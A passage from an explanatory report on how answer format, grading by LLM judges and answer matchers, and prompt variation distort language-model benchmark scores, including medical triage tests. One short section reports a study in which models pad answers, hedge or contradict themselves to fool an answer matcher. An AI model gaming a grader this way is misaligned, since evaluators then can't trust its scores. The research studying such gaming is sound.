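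The formats also differed in other ways. The original prompt asked for an explanation and a confidence figure along with the letter, while the prompt that combined the patient's message with a forced letter banned any explanation. Judges assessed only the free answers, so their mistakes affect only those results. The main statistical tests didn't account for many replies being about the same cases, which may make the differences look more certain than they are.

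A tester could isolate part of the scoring effect by letting a model answer freely, then asking it which letter best fits its answer. If the model chose D where a judge had recorded C, the two would have classified the same advice differently.

### Looking inside smaller models

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the format effect inside three open models. They gave the models the 60 patient messages, either alone or followed by an instruction to answer with one letter. Answering in free text instead of with a letter raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, from 55.0% to 71.7%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7% and that of Qwen3-8B from 75.0% to 68.3%, though the Qwen difference could easily be chance.

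The letter instruction might change how a model interprets the case, or only how it turns that interpretation into an answer. To investigate, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside a model at a particular point in the text. Here the probes predicted whether D was an acceptable answer. The table gives their AUC, the measure used earlier for the forecasts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

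| Model | Case text, letter format | Case text, free-text format | Last token before the reply, letter format | Last token before the reply, free-text format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The probes detected urgency almost perfectly from the case text in both formats. They were less accurate at the last token before the reply, where the model selects its letter, and for Qwen they were no better than chance there.

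The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a model's internal numbers into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. The features the researchers had identified as medical were active on the case text but inactive at the point where the model chose its letter. The features active there responded mostly to the answer instruction and the list of options.

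The researchers take these results as evidence that the format affects the model when it selects an answer, not while it processes the case. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. These models process text from left to right, and the letter instruction comes after the case. As the researchers acknowledge, the model's internal state on the case text therefore has to be the same in both formats, apart from small technical differences.

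The weaker signal at the last token doesn't explain the format effect either, because it is about equally weak in both formats. Likewise, the medical features weren't among the 20 most active at that token in the free-text format. A successful probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

A stronger test would change the internal features and see whether the answer changes. The researchers tried this on Gemma 3 4B by removing the features most closely linked to the letter format and by pushing the model's internal state toward the free-text format. At most 2 of the 60 answers changed. The removal was small compared with the model's overall activity, so the features may still matter, but this result provides no evidence that they cause the format effect.

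For Gemma 3 4B, part of the explanation may be which letter stood for which recommendation. When the researchers tried every other assignment of the four letters, average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the free-text score. Conditional advice explained little in any of the three models. The judges could label an answer "deferred" if it asked for more information without committing to a level of urgency, and they agreed on that label for at most 4 of the 60 answers from any model. The explanation for the larger models' results therefore may not apply to these smaller ones.

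### What remains of the warning

The format experiments make 51.6% unusable as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't show that the format caused every error ChatGPT Health made in the original study. When it under-triaged the DKA patient with lab results, the explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues published advised the patient to get medical care "soon" or listed reassuring signs. One named early or mild DKA as the most likely cause. The lab results met the criteria for a condition that needs emergency treatment. The explanations before the letter also understated the urgency, so they gave no better advice than the forced letter did. ChatGPT Health might still have answered differently without the word limit and the other instructions.

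The symptoms-only asthma vignette is harder to judge. In every format, most replies recommended something less urgent than D, and ChatGPT Health chose C in 15 of 16 responses. Changing the format won't settle whether that was a mistake, because the physicians disagreed. Those in the original study considered D the only correct answer, but the one who reviewed the replication did not. The patient could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times.

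Comparisons within one format are more reliable because both sides use the same scaffold. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a suicide crisis line below its reply. In one scenario about a patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also gave normal lab results. Both prompts forced the model to choose a letter, so that requirement alone can't explain the difference. Across seven such scenarios, the banner's appearance had no consistent relation to how serious the risk was.

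The replication also found a large effect within one format. With the original prompt for symptoms-only DKA, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants in which nobody had played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight in which friends or family had.

Tests of other chatbots have continued to find missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also required a letter from A to D and recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, so their confidence ratings wouldn't have alerted a user to the errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, and its scoring allowed for acceptable alternatives and for replies without an explicit recommendation. On 50 high-risk questions,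 ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

Follow-up questions may prevent some of these errors, as OpenAI argues, but a longer conversation can also introduce new ones. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients exchanged several messages with health chatbots designed for South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but backed down from that assessment as the conversation continued, an error that a test scoring only the first reply would have missed.

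Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test that uses conversations with scripted patient answers. If a model asked for a glucose reading, the script would supply it, and the tester would score the recommendation that followed. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. The test would also need to cover current products, because OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

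## Free answers and how they are graded

The judges that sorted free triage answers into four letters introduced errors. Grading is easier on most knowledge tests because they already include a correct answer, so the grader only has to decide whether the model's reply means the same thing. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this procedure answer matching and argue that it should replace multiple choice.

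### Answer matching step by step

The tester removes the options and gives the model only the stem, such as "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?" The model answers in its own words, perhaps "Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours." A second language model, the matcher, then receives the stem, the reply and the text of the correct option ("Jupiter") as a reference answer. It outputs 1 if the reply matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

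The matcher's prompt requires the reply to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must be within 1% of each other. The prompt also includes an instruction to compare the two texts without assessing whether the reply is correct.

Without a reference answer, a judge has to determine which planet has the shortest day before it can grade the reply. A matcher only has to recognize a paraphrase of the reference, which is usually easier. But if a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a judge only has to look for a loop, while a matcher has to determine whether two networks have the same structure, which can be very hard.

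### Agreement with other graders

Chandak and colleagues first tried the method on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by fixed rules. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A π of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Correcting for chance matters because a careless grader can often agree with the truth. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts every answer will agree with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

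For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Answer-text scoring | 0.07 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did much better than a judge with 671 billion parameters that had no reference answer. The true-or-false method often disagreed with the program on individual questions, but its errors in the two directions happened to cancel out, so it put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching.

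The table is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the program graded the same reply, but the multiple-choice mark came from a separate reply to a different prompt. Even two free answers to the same question don't always agree. The figure of 0.26 shows that a model's choice among options poorly predicts its free answer, not that the program marked the choices inaccurately.

For answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues needed human graders. Two of the researchers graded about 800 replies each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The replies came from four models. The researchers then kept only the questions that both of them considered specific enough to answer without options and that had only one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as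 the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference agreed with the humans less often, and multiple choice agreed even less. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The human graders also used the reference answers, since few people could answer such questions unaided. Their agreement with the matchers therefore shows that the matchers grade against a reference much as people do, but it doesn't show that the reference answers are correct.

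Across 17 models and both benchmarks, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher. Models wrote longer replies when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then, if their result wasn't listed, started again or went through the options one by one. This comparison applies to models that write out their reasoning. Reading only the probabilities of four letters still costs far less than either method.

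### Stems and references that don't fit

Answer matching can't use questions that depend on their options. Chandak and colleagues had a language model rate the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and only about 5,500 passed as answerable without options. The human graders then approved 493 of the 800 they sampled from these. If the same share of all 5,500 would pass, about 3,400 questions would remain, or 28% of the original test. (This is a rough estimate, because the sample was balanced across subjects.)

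Filtering also changed the mix of subjects, removing many questions from law, psychology and history but fewer from subjects with numerical answers. A drop in score between the full multiple-choice test and the filtered free-text test could therefore come partly from the change in questions. A fair comparison uses the same filtered questions in both formats.

Even a suitable question can have a reference answer that is too narrow. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) grades short answers against a list of acceptable ones, and its developers found gaps in that list when many models kept giving the same valid but unlisted synonym. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that rely on references can also miss correct answers that are less detailed than the reference or that give only some of several correct answers.

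Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for replies that are hard to grade automatically. They had an automatic grader mark each reply to SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, ten times with high randomness, then read the replies whose marks varied most. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Other difficult replies gave the right name but corrected a date in the question, or hedged so much that it was unclear whether the model had attempted an answer.

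The researchers fixed some of these problems by writing an acceptable range into each numerical reference. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. They also corrected reference dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

### How a grader's errors change a score

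A grader can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and the effect on the score depends on how good the tested model is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The formula for a measured share from the discussion of classification then becomes:

measured accuracy = 0.90 × true accuracy + 0.30 × (1 − true accuracy)

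| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge overstates the accuracy of weak models, because it accepts some of their many wrong answers, and understates the accuracy of strong ones. As in the classification examples, it also shrinks the differences between models. If one model is right 50% of the time and another 90%, their 40-point gap appears as 24 points.

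Real judges can err in either direction. The legal question-answering study *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with people's and found that they agreed 88.3% of the time. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected, so GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% by the judge's verdicts and 72.0% by people's. The judge was often stricter than people about answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. With these error rates, it would underestimate any model whose true accuracy was above about 18%.

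*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a lenient judge that checked short science answers against lists of ten required elements. The judge was wrong about 4.72% of the elements, or 0.47 per answer, and on average credited each answer with 0.46 elements too many. Because these two figures are almost equal, nearly all the errors must have been in the answer's favor. The judge's totals still had a correlation of 0.92 with the true totals. A high correlation shows that a judge ranks answers well, but its scores can still all be too high.

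A judge can have a small average error and still be unreliable. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were more lenient than human experts. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was about one point stricter than the experts on average, but its scores for individual replies differed from theirs by an average of about ten points.

Grading errors do the most damage when they differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges grade answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate under one judge's grading and 11.5 points less accurate under the other's. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. Mistral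 Large, one of the judges, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, measured as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one.

Lee and colleagues recommend correcting a score with the judge's estimated error rates, as in the earlier example of toxic comments. They show that the correction still works on a new set of answers if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's biology test does not meet that condition. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the correction increased Gemma's false deficit to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other. A different correction, which used separate hand-graded answers for each model, put Gemma ahead again but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Testers comparing models therefore need to check the judge on answers from each model.

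A model might also exploit the matcher. Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows a reply to include further possible answers, so a model might write "Jupiter or Saturn". In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models pad their answers, offer several when unsure, or give the right answer first and contradict it later. These tricks generally didn't raise scores and often lowered them. Matchers that could award partial credit were more lenient than those that could only mark answers right or wrong. One small matcher, Gemma 2 2B, gave far higher scores than the others on some questions, whether or not the answers were manipulated. The tricks were fixed instructions, though, and a developer who trained a model to score well with a particular matcher might find better ones.

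### News questions and patient cases

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on five-option questions about that day's BBC reports. For one day's questions, it also asked for free answers, which three language models graded against the reference answers. Across 850 pairs of replies, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on the grader. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

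Blind guessing explains only part of the gap, since it would have raised a score of 71% to about 77%. The remaining ten points must come from something else, such as models recognizing a detail they hadn't found on their own or ruling out distractors. Grading errors could also contribute. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers, so random errors are unlikely to matter much, but the graders could all be too strict in the same way.

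Suzgun and colleagues found the same ranking of the six chatbots in both formats, whichever grader they used. But Chandak and colleagues saw several of their 17 models change places. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they answered freely, while some open models, including a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, fell. Rankings may be more stable when there are fewer models and larger differences between them. The news test had at most 150 questions per chatbot, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, and the identical order is weak evidence about closely matched models.

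Free answers didn't consistently lower scores in Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, a test built from difficult cases of real patients, most of them with X-rays or other scans. Six cases appeared both as a multiple-choice question and as a request for a free answer. Seven chatbots answered each version, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. A surgeon graded the replies, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The verdict changed with the format in 16 pairs:

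| Case | Passed with options | Passed in free text | Passed only with options | Passed only in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn cervical spine | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed knee repair | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with other illness | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Deformity in both legs or feet of a child | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
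| Total | 8 of 42 | 12 of 42 | 6 | 10 |

The 10-to-6 split in favor of free answers is well within chance, and it depends on a single case, the cervical spine. Without that case, the split would be 6 to 4 against free answers.

The grading notes suggest why each kind of change occurred. In free text, a chatbot could pass by describing every reasonable treatment, whereas the multiple-choice version made it commit to one. The list of options could also point to something the chatbot had missed. On the case with several leg injuries, most chatbots overlooked a second fracture or got the diagnosis wrong when they answered freely, but four chose the right option when they saw the list.

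Sharma and colleagues' 95% interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, doesn't establish that the format effect is real, although they conclude that it does because it excludes zero. Each chatbot answered each version only once, and they report that the same chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates, so repeating one format would also have changed some verdicts. Other verdicts may have changed because the grading standards differed, not because of the chatbot's ability. A free answer passed if it described acceptable care, while a multiple-choice answer had to match the designated option and rest on sound reasoning.

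The two studies may disagree because the more forgiving format depends on the kind of question. A question about the date of a news event has one short answer, so a vague reply has no advantage and seeing the options can only help. A treatment plan can include several answers at once, and a grader asked whether the care is acceptable may give credit for a plan that lists several without choosing one.

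### Should free answers replace multiple choice?

In a 2025 position paper, Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple choice shouldn't be the standard format for testing language models. One reason is that people rarely use chatbots this way. Multiple-choice tasks made up 71% of the tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, but the researchers estimate that only 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. Nearly all the others asked it to produce text. A model that can recognize a good answer can't always write one, so multiple-choice questions are an unreliable substitute for the task people care about.

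They propose two formats from educational testing. In the first, constructed response, the model writes a short answer without seeing any options, as in answer matching. In the second, the model chooses an option and justifies its choice. In their example, a model asked what heat, light and sound are forms of chooses "fuel", then explains that all three are forms of energy. A program that checks only the letter marks this wrong, even though the explanation gives the right answer. On questions of opinion or common sense, where more than one option may be defensible, a good explanation could also earn partial credit.

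ClinEdge shows how an explanation can reveal that a correct choice was partly luck. For one patient, the researchers wrote a medical history that conflicted with the scan. All seven chatbots chose the right option, but three had misread the scan, so grading their explanations lowered the pass rate from 100% to 57%.

A drawback of explained answers is that someone has to grade the explanations. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that this requires new measures of quality, and cite evidence that models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers. A judge that rewards fluent writing would introduce grading errors that don't occur when the answer is a single letter.

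The researchers would keep multiple choice, which they consider suitable for testing reading comprehension and whether a model can verify objective facts. They point out that tests with open-ended requests and subjective grading are hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. Chandak and colleagues favor free answers more strongly, but they too suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside. If a model did well only when another language model graded it, that would be a reason for suspicion.

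The best argument for keeping the options is still that marking takes few resources and gives the same result every time. Developers who test hundreds of versions of a model during training may need this more than a realistic task, and so may testers working in a language or subject where nobody has compared a judge's marks with people's. But the marking is exact only if the program finds the letter. In the main news test, 137 of the 12,600 replies (about 1%) counted as errors because of their format, although the chatbot had found the right information. That is small compared with the judges' errors described above.

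The case for answer matching is stronger when a question has one short answer, the reference is sound and the tester wants to know what a user would get. But a tester can use both formats. Suzgun and colleagues used multiple choice for all 14 days of their main test, because they could score it more precisely, and collected free answers on a single later day. That day was enough to show that chatbots scoring above 90% on multiple choice do noticeably worse without listed options.

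## Estimating and reporting the error from format

When a model's score changes with the format, a tester can measure the change and attach an error bar to it. The tester scores several models in several formats and splits each score into five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + format effect + model-by-format interaction + sampling noise

The model effect is how far a model's average over all the formats is from the overall mean. The format effect is how much easier or harder a format is for all the models. The interaction is how much a particular model gains or loses in a particular format beyond these two effects. Sampling noise is the random error discussed earlier.

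Suppose two models take the same test in three formats:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 62 | 66 |
| Model B | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| A's lead | 5 | 2 | −4 | 1 |

The overall mean is 65.5, and Model A's effect is +0.5. The two models average 67.5 on Format 1, so that format's effect is +2. These add up to 68, but A scored 70 on Format 1, so the other 2 points are interaction and noise.

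When both models take the test in the same format, the format effect adds the same amount to both scores and cancels in the difference between them, so only the interaction and the noise can reverse the ranking. If A's developer used Format 3 and B's developer used Format 1, the format effect doesn't cancel. B appears to lead by 3 points (65 against 62), but Format 1 is 3.5 points easier than Format 3.

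### How uncertain is a one-point lead?

A's leads of 5, 2 and −4 have a standard deviation of 4.6. Dividing by √3 gives the average lead a standard error of 2.6 points. With only three values, the 95% interval runs from about −10 to 12, so these results don't show which model is better.

If each score comes from so many questions that sampling noise is negligible, doubling the number of questions would leave the three leads as far apart as before, and the standard error would stay at 2.6 points. Only adding formats would reduce it. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about 84 formats to reach a standard error of half a point.

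With fewer questions, part of the spread would be noise, and the tester would have to estimate that part separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) does a similar analysis with language-model judges in place of formats. It runs every combination three times because a single run can't separate the interaction among all the factors from random variation.

The figure of 2.6 is based on the assumption that the three formats are a random sample from a wider set. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same assumption about three prompt styles. This is a strong assumption because testers tend to pick familiar formats, and three similar ones will understate the spread. For a reader who cares only about these three formats, the lead is 1 point, with no format error.

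NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) draws the same distinction for questions, separating accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of the 22 models it covers may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of an average score. For one model, a simplified version is:

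variance = Q/N + F/V + I/(N × V) + R/(N × V × r)

N is the number of questions, V the number of prompt versions and r the number of runs of each question in each version. Q, F and R are the variances between questions, prompt versions and runs, and I is the variance from questions that become easier or harder in particular versions. As N grows, every term shrinks except F/V.

An error bar that leaves out F/V therefore becomes more misleading as the test grows. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Ordinary 95% intervals, based on one judge model and one prompt, were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of a single setup.

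Messing also estimated the interaction for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The data covered 17 models and six harnesses, the programs that give an agent its instructions and tools. The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A gap between two models tested with a single harness therefore has a standard error of about 5 points (3.5 × √2) from this source alone. The leaderboard's intervals, which include only variation between reruns, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added the variation between harnesses and tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

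### Testing with many prompts

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued for using many prompts, based on a test of 20 models on 39 tasks. For most of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instruction and checked the results by hand, which left roughly 200 versions per task. The effect of a small edit can depend on the model. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

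On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This overstates the problem, because some pairs would disagree by chance. Two hundred paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions. But the rankings agreed strongly across all the paraphrases on only two of the 25 tasks.

Mizrahi and colleagues propose different summaries for different purposes. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product needs the score with the best prompt, checked on fresh questions to remove the upward bias of picking a maximum. A developer describing a new model should report the average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 74% with its best prompt and averaged 17%. They also define a combined score:

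combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

For Falcon that is 0.74 × 0.43, or 32%.

A good estimate of the average doesn't require the expense of running every question with every prompt. For four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for each question and repeated the procedure 20 times. Even a single pass can greatly reduce the error from format. In the example of models A and B, format contributes a standard error of 4.6 points to A's lead when all 1,000 questions use one format. Spreading the same questions over 100 formats, ten to each, lowers it to 0.46 with no additional model runs, provided both models see each question in the same format.

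Ten questions say little about any single format, however. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, address this with a method called PromptEval, which estimates the score for each prompt from a small share of the possible runs. Its simplest version assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − d))

where t is how easy the prompt makes the test and d is how difficult the question is. With t = 1, a question with d = 0 has a 73% chance of a correct answer and one with d = 2 has a 27% chance. The program fits these values to the observed answers and predicts the missing ones. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates of the spread over 100 prompts for the cost of two ordinary evaluations. The median takes the fewest runs to estimate, and the extremes take more. The formula also assumes that a prompt which helps on one question helps on all of them, so it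 can miss a prompt that confuses a model only on, say, questions containing "not".

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompts. Overall scores varied little, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, most models' scores differed by about 10 points on average between their best and worst prompts. Subjects average about 250 questions, so changes on individual questions cancel out less than over the whole test.

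The same cancellation explains two recent results that seem to conflict. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered prompts with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes that keep the meaning. For each model, it divided the variance in correctness into a part from the questions and a part from the prompts. If a model answers a question correctly in a share p of the versions, the prompt part for that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is always right or always wrong.

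Prompts accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU, prompts accounted for over half. But Messing found that prompt wording explained only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU for three models, whose accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts.

Romanou and colleagues measured single answers, while Messing measured an average over 200 questions, in which many opposite changes cancel out. Romanou and colleagues' larger share also includes the effect of typos and, because they ran each prompt once, any random variation between runs. Even so, rankings of similar models change easily. A single kind of alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases.

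### Scores that discount inconsistent answers

Averaging over formats gives partial credit for a question that a model answers correctly only some of the time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* proposes a stricter score, Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy (CoRA). The tester makes up to 26 versions of each five-option question by shuffling the options, replacing a distractor with "none of the above", or offering only the correct option and one distractor. The score is then:

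CoRA = ordinary accuracy × [1 − (ordinary accuracy − accuracy in every version)]

"Accuracy in every version" is the share of questions the model gets right every time. If a model scores 80% on the original test and gets 66% of the questions right in every version, CoRA is 0.80 × (1 − 0.14), or 69%. For MedLlama3, a medical model whose ordinary score was close to GPT-4o's, CoRA was less than half of ordinary accuracy, so the gap between its two accuracies must have been more than 50 points.

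CoRA depends heavily on how many versions of each question the tester makes. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each version right would get all 26 versions right on only 45% of questions. CoRA also penalizes inconsistency only mildly in weak models. If a model gets 20% of questions right on the original test but only 10% right in every version, it is inconsistent on half the questions it originally got right, yet its CoRA is still 18%.

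As with reordered options, a consistent answer can still be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four financial datasets, three of them multiple-choice exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, with three versions of each alteration, and rated consistency from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. Nearly half of all the wrong answers (77.7% of that 60%) were identical in every version.

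Consistent answers were still more likely to be correct. From the reported counts, 5.8% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones. A tester who kept only consistent answers would lower the error rate by a third but keep most of the errors. Comparing the two models' answers wouldn't catch all of these errors, since the models shared 159 consistent errors, while independent mistakes would have produced about 45.

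Zhang and colleagues treat the exam keys as unambiguous, but some of these shared errors may come from bad keys like those Yue and Vance found in MMLU. In the equation for a score, a mistake that is the same in every format lowers the model effect and adds nothing to the interaction, so no analysis of variation between formats can detect it.

### When is a format effect an error?

A score averaged over several formats still depends on which formats someone chose. Treating a difference between formats as an error therefore needs justification.

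One view is that whether a format effect counts as an error depends on the score's intended use. If a model loses eight points when it has to reply in JSON, the loss matters to a company whose software reads JSON but not to a person chatting with the model. This fits with construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. They found that 21.1% of benchmarks require structured formats such as JSON at least in part, and that only 53.4% present evidence of validity. They recommend testing the ability to follow the format separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure doesn't count as a lack of knowledge.

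A second view is that each format measures a different ability and none of the measurements is wrong. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, reports that models with over 94% on multiple choice can score below 25% when they have to complete a text and below 10% when they have to find errors in one. Guessing can't explain such a gap, because a model that knew 25% of the answers and guessed the rest blindly among four options would reach only about 44%. Recognizing an answer and producing it seem to be different skills here, although the open questions may also have covered harder facts.

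The choice between these views affects the statistics. Messing averages only over prompts that measure the same thing, so the answer format and the scoring stay fixed. In the MMLU test, Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it didn't ask for a letter and many of the replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The size of the format error therefore depended on whether that prompt belonged in the test, which is a matter of judgment and can't be calculated.

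The second view is convincing when a format changes what the model has to do, such as recalling an answer instead of recognizing it, but much less so when only a space or a punctuation mark changes. A model may consistently fail when a question mark separates the solved examples, but nobody needs to measure that ability. A tester can average scores over details that the intended use doesn't specify, and report scores separately for formats that require different skills.

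If the three formats are different wordings of one instruction and users will write their own, the right summary for models A and B is the average lead of 1 point, with its standard error of 2.6. If instead Format 1 offers lettered options and Format 3 asks for a free-text answer, someone choosing a chatbot should look at Format 3, where B leads by 4 points.

### What a report should state

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to interpret such results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for evaluations that leaves interpretation out of its scope. To judge a score, a reader needs at least the following:

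| What to state | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, and whether the formats are a sample or the complete set of interest | Decide whether the score applies to their own case |
| Full prompt, with scaffold, solved examples and chat template | Repeat the test |
| Readout, its code, and the share of replies it couldn't read | Separate scoring failures from wrong answers |
| Option mass, if the readout uses probabilities | Check that the model was about to give a permitted answer |
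| Number of formats tried, and how the tester chose the reported one | Allow for the bias of picking the best |
| Every model's score in every format | Calculate the interaction and see whether the ranking holds |
| Standard errors, with the sources of variation they include | Avoid treating a rerun-only interval as the full uncertainty |
| Flip rate when the options move | See how stable the individual answers are |

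Developers have often left even the prompt out of their reports. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the papers introducing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't disclose the instructions used in their tests.

The number of attempts matters because a developer can gain a lot by reporting only the best result. Messing notes that 27 private versions of Llama 4 were on Chatbot Arena before its launch and only the top score became public. If a single judge model with one prompt replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 56 points to a model's rating on the site's chess-style scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut this gain to 32 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) argues for reporting stable performance instead of the peak. It proposes measuring the spread in a first set of trials and using it to calculate how many trials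 the final result needs. A tester can decide how many formats to use in the same way.

A tester could report the result for the two models above in two sentences: "Model A scored 70, 66 and 62 in three formats that we fixed before testing, and model B scored 65, 64 and 66. A's average lead is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.6 points from differences between formats." A tester who can run only one format can't calculate that standard error, and should say that the ranking applies to the format tested.
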